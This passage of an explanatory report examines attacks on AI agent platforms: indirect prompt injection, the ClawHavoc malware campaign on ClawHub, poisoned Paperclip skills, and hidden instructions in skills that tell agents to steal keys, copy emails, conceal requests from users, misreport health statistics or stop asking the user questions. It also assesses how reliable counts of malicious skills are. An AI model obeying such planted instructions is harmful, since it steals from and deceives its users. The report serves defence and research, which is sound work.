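# Attacks on AI agent platforms, and when to invest in their security

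## What is an AI agent platform, and why would anyone attack it?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and take actions through tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a browser or an email account. An agent platform consists of the software, services and marketplaces that people use to run agents, extend them and connect them to other systems. Two examples are Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that its owner can message through apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw took off in late January 2026 and quickly became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever, according to *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026).

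The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that "agent" has no settled definition. For security, it is useful to contrast agents with chatbots. A chatbot returns text, which has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it, whereas an agent takes actions itself, often many in a row before anyone looks at what it has done.

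### One task, from request to action

Suppose a bookkeeper asks the agent on her laptop to fill in a supplier form that arrived by email and send it back.

A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines her message with a standing set of instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it all to the model as one text. The model can answer in words or output a tool call, a structured request such as a search of the inbox. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* calls one such round trip a turn, and the loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call. In Anthropic's example, repairing the failing tests in one file takes four turns, and a large job can chain dozens of tool calls. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle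 and adds a final stage, in which the program saves the session to disk.

The inbox is outside the agent, so the first tool call has to go through a connection. A common one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents call outside tools and data sources. Each tool or source sits behind an MCP server, a program that lists the operations it offers and carries them out. The Model Context Protocol project compares the standard to a USB-C port. Ten agents and twenty tools could need two hundred custom connections without MCP, whereas with it each of the thirty programs has to support only one protocol. This convenience brings security risks, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Users typically install MCP servers straight from code repositories, with no mandatory review, and some servers run on the user's own machine with the user's access.

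The form is a PDF, and the bookkeeper has installed a skill for PDFs. A skill is an add-on for an agent that usually runs with the user's own permissions. It is a folder of written instructions and, optionally, scripts. The only file the format requires is SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose, according to Agent Skills' *What are skills*.

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and used a PDF skill as the worked example in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). At start-up, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt. The bookkeeper's request matches the PDF skill's description, so the agent reads the full SKILL.md, then a second file about forms, and runs a bundled Python script that lists the form's fields. The agent doesn't have to include the script's code in the model's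 input, which saves space but also means the agent can run code its model has never processed.

One field requires the company's registration number. The agent finds it in its memory, here a notes file it saved during an earlier job. Finally, the model outputs a call to send the email. Depending on its settings, the harness may pause for approval first. Anthropic's development kit, for example, lets the operator approve some tools in advance, block others and require a prompt for the rest. OpenClaw, in its default configuration for a machine with one trusted owner, runs shell commands without asking for approval, which its developers defend as a deliberate choice for ease of use. Once the harness runs the call, the email goes out under the bookkeeper's name.

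She probably found her skill on a marketplace, a public registry from which users or agents install skills and other add-ons. These registries grew quickly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites crawls of a single marketplace that found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. By March 2026, other researchers had counted 238,180 distinct skills across three distribution platforms and the code-hosting site GitHub. Li and colleagues report that the major community marketplaces require no security review before publication. In its launch post, Anthropic warned that malicious skills could steal data, and advised users to install only from trusted sources and to audit anything else.

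### Why agents attract attackers

An attacker could exploit the same task by hiding an instruction in the supplier's email. A line of white text on a white background tells the reader to forward last month's invoices to an unfamiliar address. The bookkeeper cannot see it, but the agent's mail tool returns it with the rest of the message, and the harness adds it to the text that the model receives. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or email, to make the agent act for the attacker. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

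The weakness comes from how language models work. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next. Nothing marks the bookkeeper's sentence as a command and the supplier's as data. Databases once had a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the user's input as an instruction. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent cure, because they have no inherent distinction between instructions and data, even when developers label outside text as data or train a model to favour its owner's instructions. OpenClaw's developers also tell users that prompt injection is unsolved and can arrive through any page, attachment or pasted log, even when only the owner can message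 the agent.

A chatbot has this weakness too, but an agent is worth attacking because of what it can reach. It needs a key to the bookkeeper's mailbox to send her mail, and most useful agents hold several such keys. OpenClaw's documentation shows that WhatsApp credentials, logins for AI models and full session transcripts are all stored in files under one folder in the user's home directory. Criminals already have infostealers, malware that collects passwords, keys and wallets from a computer and sends them to the attacker. Infostealers can search an agent's folder too.

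Agents also run code. On a laptop, a skill's script typically has all the user's permissions, so an attacker who gets a malicious skill installed needs no further break-in. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that such attacks skip the usual exploitation stage. They are supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or add-ons they chose to install. The damage depends on the platform. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what a program can touch, on Anthropic's cloud service, but with full local rights under Claude Code, although Claude Code has since gained optional isolation modes. Claims about what skills can do often apply to only one way of running them.

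Security engineers have long called this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The actions look legitimate in the logs because a trusted agent performed them, so nobody notices for some time.

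Practitioners sum up the danger of data theft as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal never to give one agent all three at once. That is hard to follow for a job like the supplier form, which requires access to an inbox, a stranger's email and a reply. A narrower rule, such as letting the agent write only to approved recipients, would block the theft and still let the agent return the form, but someone has to maintain the list. The rule also would not stop a skill whose script encrypts the disk for ransom.

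An agent's model is also harder to repair after an attack than ordinary software, where an engineer can trace a failure to particular lines, change them and test that the hole has closed. Hayum and colleagues stress that an agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters, so there is no line to change, and even after retraining it is hard to confirm that a weakness has gone. The harness, permissions and marketplace are ordinary software, so engineers can repair them in the usual way.

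### How a skill differs from an extension or a package

Add-ons are an old target, and a skill has two obvious relatives. One is the browser extension. The other is the software package, a bundle of code that a programmer downloads from a registry such as npm, which serves the JavaScript language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, rated all three early in 2026:

| | Browser extension | npm package | Agent skill |
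|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | In a sandbox | With full access | With full access |
| Vetting | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | None | None | High |
| Main points of attack | Web pages, network | The build process | Files, network, the language model |

Skills differ from browser extensions mostly in how permissions work. A Chrome extension must declare the permissions it needs, and the browser shows some of them to the user before installation. Google's *Declare permissions* explains that this requirement helps limit the damage if malware takes over the extension. A skill's header has a similar-looking field, but it grants permission without restricting anything. Pandey and colleagues explain that when an author lists a tool there, at least one major agent stops asking for confirmation before using it, while every unlisted tool stays available. Of the 6,061 skills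 whose headers they could read, only 770 declared anything, and 59% of those understated what their contents could do. Earlier research on phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite, that developers tended to ask for more permissions than they needed. They do this because those platforms enforce the list, so an app that asks for too little breaks.

Skills differ less from npm packages than much writing on the subject implies. Both run with full access and get little vetting, so the scripts in a skill are a familiar danger. The new danger is that an attacker can write the harmful step in plain English in SKILL.md and leave the agent to carry it out, which gives a scanner that looks for bad code nothing to find. The agent also picks and loads skills by itself as the task requires, so a person has fewer chances to read them.

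ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, had a stricter design. They ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations in a declared list, and had to pass a review before publication. Much of their safety came from their restriction to a narrow type of remote call. Few people built or used them, however, and OpenAI closed the system in April 2024. Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake to that restriction and to the programming skill that plugins required.

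### Attacks, demonstrations and flaws

Reports on agent security mix three kinds of evidence that support different conclusions. In a confirmed attack, a real attacker has acted against real users or systems. In a demonstration, a researcher plays the attacker to show that a method works. An exposed flaw is a weakness or risky capability found in a live product, with no sign that an attacker has used it.

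The ransomware skill of December 2025 was a demonstration. Researchers at Cato CTRL, a security firm's threat laboratory, took a harmless-looking skill for making GIF images and showed that it could silently download and run MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program. Li and colleagues put this case first among their "real-world incidents", directly before a February 2026 campaign in which criminals planted at least 1,184 malicious skills on a major marketplace. Only the campaign is a confirmed attack. (Later in the same work they do grade each threat by the strength of its evidence.)

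The largest numbers are for exposed flaws. Liu, Wang and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability pattern in 26.1% of them. They say their method cannot reliably distinguish deliberate malice from careless code or a feature that merely could do harm. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half of the 6,309 skills they studied could run shell commands, which many legitimate skills need to do.

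Somebody has to run a skill and see it do harm to confirm that it is malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues began with 98,380 skills and picked out 4,287 that looked suspicious. They ran those in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys, then examined by hand the 762 that set off an alarm. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. That is a minimum, because they never ran the skills that had looked clean. The study shows that real attackers had published working malware, but not how many people installed it.

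Attacks on agents also differ from attacks made with agents, in which the agent is the criminal's own tool and the victim may never have used one. The espionage campaign known as GTG-1002, the case most likely to cause confusion, was an attack made with an agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe state-sponsored hackers who used Claude Code to automate reconnaissance, credential theft and movement through networks, with 80–90% of the tactical work running autonomously. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite the same campaign as an example of a malicious skill planting a backdoor on a user, but counting it that way would add an attack on agent users that did not happen.

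### The question of timing

Anyone who builds an agent platform has to decide when to pay for its security. They can invest proactively, funding reviews, sandboxes and binding permission lists before any attacker appears, or reactively, releasing the product first and spending the money where attackers strike. Early spending may protect against attacks that would never have come, and may slow a product that has yet to find its users. If the builder waits, the first victims are harmed before the weaknesses are fixed, and by then thousands of add-ons may depend on the permissive design. Hayum and colleagues see agents heading for one of two failures: either excessive caution stalls adoption, or adoption continues unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. A builder needs to know which mistake would do more harm, and whether there is any way to tell before the attacks begin.

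## How have criminals used marketplaces for agent skills?

Criminals arrived at ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, within days of when large numbers of users did. Researchers can date most of what happened to the day, which makes it a useful case for studying when to invest in security.

### The attack on ClawHub, day by day

According to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026), uploads of agent skills were flat until mid-January 2026 and then grew exponentially. In this period, OpenClaw changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, causing confusion that impostors could exploit. The later dates come mainly from Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a reconstruction by the emergency-response team of a Chinese antivirus company.

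| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from first malicious skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Uploads of skills begin to climb steeply | About −12 |
| 27 January | First malicious skill appears, posing as a trading bot for the betting site Polymarket | 0 |
| 28–29 January | Three more appear | 1–2 |
| 31 January | Seven accounts upload 386 malicious skills | 4 |
| 1 February | The security company Koi discloses the campaign | 5 |
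| 3 February | OpenClaw's community announces that it has removed the skills by hand | 7 |
| 5 February | Antiy counts 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, 60 of them still live | 9 |
| 16 February | Koi's own count reaches 824 | 20 |

The first known attack therefore came less than two weeks after OpenClaw became popular. The gap is twelve days if counted from 15 January, but the rise in popularity has no exact starting day. Hayum and colleagues put it in late January, which would shrink the gap to a few days or nothing. The earliest malicious upload that Antiy's analysts found dates from 27 January, though they may have missed an earlier one. Mass uploading began on 31 January.

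Almost anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub. According to Snyk, which sells security tools to programmers, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least one week old. ClawHub had no security review and no code signing (cryptographic proof of who made a file). If the one-week rule already applied in January, whoever uploaded the first malicious skill used a GitHub account opened by 20 January.

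By the start of February the marketplace held 2,857 skills. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to audit all of them and checked its findings himself. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills, of which 335 used nearly identical tactics, and named that campaign ClawHavoc. A day later, *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published by Google's file-scanning service VirusTotal, traced 314 malicious skills to a single account, hightower6eu. Antiy's total of 1,184 malicious packages is higher because it covers everything that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including packages no longer there. Antiy attributes them to twelve accounts, two of which uploaded 90% of the packages. The number of people behind the accounts is unknown.

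Koi may not have been the first to document a coordinated campaign. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) credits a group called OpenSourceMalware with documenting the first one, which used more than 30 skills.

The attackers kept publishing malicious skills after the removals. On 2 February a Snyk researcher found a skill posing as ClawHub's own command-line tool, with 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it the next day. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that within hours a colleague found it back under a slightly altered name, with nearly 100 installs. The marketplace grew from 3,498 skills on 5 February to more than 10,700 on 16 February, or about 650 a day. The attackers' newer disguises included fake security scanners. Koi concluded that a new ecosystem needs security tools before it reaches critical mass, because manual review can't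 keep up once there are a couple of thousand skills.

### From a search to a stolen wallet

The attackers began by choosing names that people would search for. Koi lists 111 skills for cryptocurrency wallets and trading, 57 for YouTube, 34 for betting on Polymarket, 28 that posed as automatic updaters and 17 for Google's office tools. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's own, to catch people who mistyped it. The attackers wrote 500 to 700 lines of documentation for a skill, which made it look like the work of a diligent developer. Antiy CERT thinks they probably used AI to help write it.

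In a section on prerequisites, the attacker claimed that the skill would not work until the user had installed a small helper program. Windows users got a link to an archive on GitHub, with its password printed beside it. The attacker used a password to prevent antivirus software from scanning the archive's contents. Mac users got a link to a text-sharing site, with a line to copy into the Mac's command window. That line displayed a legitimate-looking address while it fetched a program from the attacker's server.

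In this method, which security researchers call ClickFix, the criminal persuades the victim to run the harmful command. The attackers reused methods that had worked elsewhere. ClickFix had spread around the world since 2024, and Koi's researchers had already seen impostor packages on npm and in browser-extension stores.

Because the malware was stored elsewhere, a scanner had little to find in the skill itself. VirusTotal examined one skill that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the text-sharing sites also let the attackers swap in new malware without changing the published skill.

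On a Mac, the "helper" was Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that its makers rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It showed a fake system prompt for the user's password, which gave it wider access to the machine. It then collected saved passwords, browser logins, Telegram sessions, documents, SSH keys (which programmers use to log in to servers) and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and sent it all to the attacker in one archive. A thief with the keys to a wallet can move the money at once, and no bank can reverse the payment. The Windows version could also record keystrokes. Some of the fake updaters also scheduled a recurring job on the computer, so the infection survived even if the owner deleted the skill.

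None of the reports shows how often users ran the harmful command themselves and how often their agents ran it. Koi and Antiy describe a person reading and following the prerequisites. Unit 42 describes the same text as an instruction to the agent, and OpenClaw's default settings allow an agent to run such a command without asking. The difference matters for defence because warning users doesn't stop an agent from running the command, and training a model to refuse doesn't help if the user pastes it in by hand.

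Antiy argues that technical skill did little to protect OpenClaw users. Many are programmers who would distrust a program that arrived by email, but they are less wary in a developer marketplace because installing helper tools is a routine part of their work.

A few attackers put harmful code in the skill itself. One hid a remote-control connection in a working Polymarket tool of more than 460 lines. VirusTotal found that the connection opened as soon as an agent loaded the script, even if only to read its help text. Another published a weather skill that fetched real forecasts but also sent out the file where OpenClaw users keep their keys for paid AI services. That skill targeted the agent's own secrets, whereas ClawHavoc mostly used the marketplace to distribute ordinary malware.

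VirusTotal listed both cases among five techniques that it saw criminals "actively" abusing, but the other three are weaker evidence and are better classed as demonstrations. VirusTotal describes one of them, a skill that adds an attacker's key to a server, as a proof of concept. The other two were built to spread from agent to agent. One looks to VirusTotal like an art project or social experiment, and the other is benign, according to its author.

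The reports count uploads and downloads, but none names a victim of the February campaign or estimates the losses. The 60 packages that Antiy found still live had 14,285 downloads between them, an average of 238 each. A download could lead to a theft only if a person or agent installed the fake prerequisite and the malware found something worth taking. Download counts can also be inflated by automated scripts, by researchers who fetch every skill to scan it, or by attackers who want to look popular. Most of the reports come from firms that sell protection, and not all of these firms are independent of one another, since Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own. Thefts could also be undercounted, because someone whose wallet is emptied a week later may never connect the loss with a skill. Researchers recovered working malware and found live servers behind it, so the campaign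 was real, but it could have had a handful of victims or thousands.

### Skills that passed screening

The February reports prompted ClawHub to start scanning skills and blocking downloads of those it judged malicious. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills still available. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the findings on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

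Two of the five were nearly copies of ClawHavoc. On 17 May one account published two assistants for TradingView, a website for charting prices. Both used the same fake prerequisite and the same kind of text-sharing page as ClawHavoc. Only the server and the malware, another Mac infostealer, were new. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of the skills and returned no verdict on the other, even though more than 300 skills in the first wave had followed the same pattern and three and a half months had passed since the disclosure. This is a problem for any strategy of waiting to see where attackers strike, because the defender also has to turn the lesson into a working defence.

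The attacker behind a third skill, omnicogg, put a harmful instruction at the top of a text file and padded the file with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, so they missed the instruction. JFrog, another security company, had exposed the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. Its malware came from a server that the ClawHavoc attackers had used, which was still running more than three months after researchers first published its address.

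In the remaining two cases, the operators made money from the agent's own actions and needed no infostealer. One skill, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its author instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products before answering any question about money, and to always use the affiliate links in that list. The author could change the list at any time without updating the skill. Older affiliate schemes hijack a link the user was about to click. With money-radar, the agent also produced the recommendation, and the user received it as expert advice. The harm is hard to judge, since some users may have opened an account that suited them anyway.

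The other skill, letssendit, set up what Unit 42 calls a novel case of a pump-and-dump scheme run through agents. Agents that installed it pooled their owners' Solana coins in the operator's wallet. Once enough had joined, the operator would buy a new token at its lowest price before allocating any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell as the price rose. Unit 42 does not report how many agents took part, how much they paid in or what outside buyers lost, though in principle someone could add up the deposits from Solana's public ledger.

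These two schemes are harder to police than malware. Antivirus programs scan for hostile code, but here the agent was doing things its owner might have wanted, such as recommending a broker or buying a token, so a reviewer would have to find out who profits from those actions.

Unit 42 gives no count of victims or losses for any of the five. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts after receiving the report. It is unknown how many other malicious skills were still live and undetected, but it was evidently possible to get past the scanners. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR did this in the same month with a harmless test skill, which AIR says reached 26,000 agents.

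### Clean copies that later turned malicious

Scanning a skill at publication cannot catch one that becomes harmful only later. In July 2026 an attacker with the GitHub name karli-paperclip exploited this on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. This account comes from *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* by Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents.

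On 2 July the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under an almost identical organisation name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, which began to collect installs on skills.sh, with one listed at 2,264 by 5 July. On 6 July the attacker hid malicious code elsewhere in the copied software, but did not change the skills' instructions until 11 July, when they added a malicious setup guide in seven places. That day the copied skills reached number eight on the skills.sh trending list.

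The attacker hid the change by exploiting the fact that an agent loads a skill's main file first and the others only when needed. The main files described legitimate work and referred the agent to the setup guide if Paperclip was missing, so a careful user who read only the main file would have found nothing wrong. In the guide, the attacker presented the fake copy as the only supported version, warned agents away from the real package, and instructed them to download a program, run it and delete it.

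In this campaign the agent could carry out the whole attack without a person pasting anything. ClawHavoc had concentrated on cryptocurrency wallets, but on a Mac or Linux machine this program checked 127 locations for SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, package-registry tokens and the settings of AI coding tools. Programmers use these keys to run their employers' systems, so a single infected laptop could expose a company and its customers.

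The same attacker also published two poisoned packages on PyPI, the long-established Python registry. Researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. Zenity found the skills late on 1 August while testing a large batch for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing.

This is close to a natural experiment on how much an established security community helps, since the same attacker used the same type of malware on PyPI and skills.sh. The comparison is imperfect because the PyPI packages contained executable code, which scanners are good at finding, while the skills contained written instructions in a secondary file. Early detection also did not stop every download, as PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July. But researchers were already watching PyPI for this kind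 of package, while the discovery on skills.sh depended on someone preparing a talk.

When the campaign ended, the install counters for the Paperclip family totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity warns that this is not a count of people. The registry counts installs, which may include the same user many times, and the total adds up several skills that shared a repository and referred to one another. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, as one would expect if most installations fetched the whole set. By August, individual skills had counters near 300,000, which fits the same pattern. The total is therefore consistent with fewer than 300,000 installations of the set, some of them repeated or automated and some made before the skills turned malicious. Not every later installation led to a theft, since the agent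 first had to reach the setup guide and follow it, or run the poisoned software another way.

Headlines and announcements often omit these qualifications. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called the installs "downloads" in its headline, although the article acknowledges that Zenity could not say how many people had fallen victim. When Zenity announced a $125 million funding round, it wrote that one malicious skill had "Reached 250,000 Machines". It may have meant a different skill, but if it meant one of these, it treated the number of installs as the number of computers. Zenity's tests do confirm that the attacker's server was distributing a working infostealer in July. Neither Zenity Labs nor TechRadar identifies a victim or reports a loss.

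The Paperclip copies were one of several families of malicious skills. At the Black Hat security conference on 6 August, Zenity (2026) said it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries, and launched its free scanning service in the same announcement. TechRadar adds that Zenity also found hundreds of package names that somebody had reserved but left empty, apparently for future attacks.

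### Malicious skills without malicious code

By October, many malicious skills relied on written instructions to the agent instead of code. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes 35,878 skills that people had submitted for scanning. VirusTotal's analysts classed 6,637 as malicious, and 62% of those, or roughly 4,100, contained only written instructions and no malicious code.

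These figures describe what people sent to VirusTotal, not what users installed. A file may come from a victim, a worried administrator or a researcher testing a scanner. VirusTotal doesn't report the number of installs, victims or losses, so its analysis is evidence of attackers' methods but not of the damage they did.

Most of the authors made no attempt at concealment. Anyone who opened the file could read the instruction, although some authors had worded it to look routine. In 90 skills, or 1.4% of the malicious ones, the author had hidden it:

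- In 56 skills, the instruction came after a long run of blank lines, between 78 and 825 of them, so a person scrolling through would think the file had ended. A scanner that cuts long files short could miss it too.
- In 28, it was inside a comment that websites leave out when they display the page. The agent reads the raw file, comment included.
- In six, the author used invisible characters, either to encode a whole message or to break up suspicious phrases so that a keyword search would not match them.

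VirusTotal regards these counts as minimums. Some of the hidden messages were tests with harmless payloads, including one that would open the calculator and lists Snyk's research team as its author. Others had an obvious criminal use. A skill for sending sales emails contained an instruction, after 672 blank lines, to send a blind copy of every message to an outside address, together with the user's research spreadsheet. Four skills advertised as helping with connections to online services contained a hidden request for all the user's access keys. Their author described the request as a standard security check and told the agent not to mention it.

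One skill in the collection was designed to give a false answer rather than steal anything. It retrieves health statistics from the World Health Organization, but its author added a final line, after 733 blank lines, telling the agent to always report the incidence of malaria in Nigeria as zero. The attack sends no passwords off the machine and runs no unfamiliar programs, so a user would discover it only by checking the answer against another source.

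## How common are malicious skills, and how reliable are the counts?

Published estimates of how many agent skills are malicious differ by a factor of several hundred. Researchers who confirmed each case by hand have found rates as low as one in a thousand, while *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills by March 2026. Most of the gap exists because a scanner's warning is much weaker evidence than a confirmed case, and because one publisher who uploads hundreds of near-copies can multiply a marketplace's rate fiftyfold.

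### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues made the most thorough count, which produced the 0.16% figure. In January 2026 they collected 25,187 skills from the registry skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com, both of which index skills stored on GitHub. They then narrowed the collection in three steps.

The researchers first searched for suspicious text. They wrote 14 patterns for common attack behavior, such as reading saved keys or downloading a script and running it at once, and used a program to look for them in the skills' scripts. Attackers can phrase a written instruction in endless ways, so the researchers also had a language model, GPT-5.2, read each SKILL.md for hidden orders and attempts to override the user. This step flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%. A match proves little by itself, since an honest backup tool also reads a key and sends data elsewhere.

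Next they ran each of the 4,287 skills several times in containers holding fake keys, with different requests and a 60-second limit. In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside server.

Finally, two of the researchers separately examined the code and logs of the 762 skills that had been flagged while running. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought this at least probable, and only 157, about one in five, met that standard. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal functions look suspicious, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

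The team reports a precision of 99.6%, meaning that almost everything its method calls malicious really is, but the test left out the borderline cases where mistakes are most likely. The malicious skills in the test came from the 157 already confirmed, and the harmless ones came from skills that had matched no pattern. The registries later removed all 157, which is some evidence that they were malicious, although an operator has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware.

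The number of malicious skills the researchers missed is harder to estimate. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 1.9% were real attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. If the same share holds for all 4,130, there are about 78 more malicious skills, and the rate rises to 0.24%. They labelled another 93.2% of the sample "dormant malware" because the code contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. That label is hard to accept, because plenty of legitimate software contains code that runs only under certain conditions, and nobody saw these skills do harm, which was the standard for the 157 confirmed skills. Counting them as malicious would raise the rate above 4%.

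Liu, Chen and colleagues found two main types of attack:

- **Data thieves** (110 skills) fetch a program from an outside server and run it, usually to collect passwords and keys.
- **Agent hijackers** (16 skills) use written instructions to turn the agent against its user. One, called Slack Bridge, forbade the agent to use the tool with which it asks its user questions.

Eight skills both stole data and hijacked the agent, and 23 did neither. Software that monitors running code can catch data theft but will usually miss hijacking, because the hijacking instructions are written in prose.

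A single publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare. All of them shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. Of the 85, 83 fetched and ran outside code, and at most eight of those can also have been hijackers, so at least 75 of the 110 data thieves must have come from this publisher. The ratio of seven thieves to one hijacker therefore mostly reflects one template. Without this publisher, the count falls to 72 of 98,295 skills, or 0.07%.

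### What one campaign does to a rate

The effect was much larger on ClawHub. Koi's audit of 1 February found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 11.9%. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) notes that 335 of them belonged to the ClawHavoc campaign, which passed malware off as a required helper program. Excluding those 335 leaves 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%.

Both rates are correct. The higher one describes the skills listed that day, and the lower one is a better guide to the marketplace between campaigns. Someone who installed twenty skills at random that day would have had a 92% chance of getting at least one malicious one, compared with about 5% at the lower rate. A platform builder needs to know both rates and how fast the rate can rise, because a low average doesn't predict a sudden jump. Antiy's analysts found no malicious upload before 27 January, and five days later about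 one listing in eight was malicious.

Different methods can also produce very different rates for the same marketplace in the same week. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%, using data up to 3 February that came almost entirely from ClawHub. That is a sixth of Koi's rate. The Snyk team counted only skills it had confirmed by hand, and it ran out of time before reviewing everything its scanner had flagged. The scanner had found a critical problem in 534 skills, so even if the scanner missed no malicious skills, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 13.4%.

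It is also misleading to divide a running total by a single day's listings. Dividing Antiy's historical total of 1,184 malicious packages by the 3,498 skills that ClawHub listed on 5 February gives 34%, but only 60 of those packages were still available, which gives 1.7%. Readers could also easily mistake one count for two independent findings when it is attributed to different companies. *ASTELD* (2026) credits the security company Bitdefender with finding 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 (7.7%), while Koi published the same total as its own count.

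Later studies covered far more skills. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, examined 66,157 ClawHub skills in a snapshot dated 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95%. Two accounts had supplied 552 of them, including hightower6eu, which had been notorious since February. OpenClaw's community had announced the removal of the skills in hightower6eu's campaign long before the snapshot, so the snapshot probably included archived copies that users could no longer install. If so, the rate users faced in April was closer to 0.11%, which is the rate when the two accounts are excluded.

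Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills on three marketplaces. They reviewed 359 that their detector had flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious, or 0.10% of the total. They report a precision of 83% for the detector, but this excludes 80 security-testing tools and 121 skills on which the reviewers could not agree. If all 121 were malicious, the rate would be 0.19%. If none were, only 36% of the 359 were malicious. The count may be too low, because the detector found just 52% of planted attacks in laboratory tests with the same settings. On the other hand, 49 of the 131 were openly malicious, some with words like "stealer" in the title, and the researchers suspect that people had uploaded such skills as tests.

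| Study | Source and date (2026) | Skills | Confirmed malicious | Rate | Rate without the largest publishers or campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | 0.24% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mainly ClawHub, 3 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Not reported |
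| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% | 0.11% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Lobehub, ClawHub and skills.sh | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% | Not reported |

The overall rates range from 0.10% to 11.9%, but they are fairly close together when the largest publishers or campaign are excluded. Between campaigns, about one or two skills in a thousand appear to be malicious. That is probably an underestimate, because most of these teams closely examined only the skills that an automatic filter flagged. Excluding the largest source of malicious skills also necessarily lowers the rate.

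Counting publishers would avoid much of this trouble. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes 703 malicious skills that real attackers put on ClawHub. They came from only 50 accounts, two of which uploaded 569 of them.

### Why scanners flag so many skills

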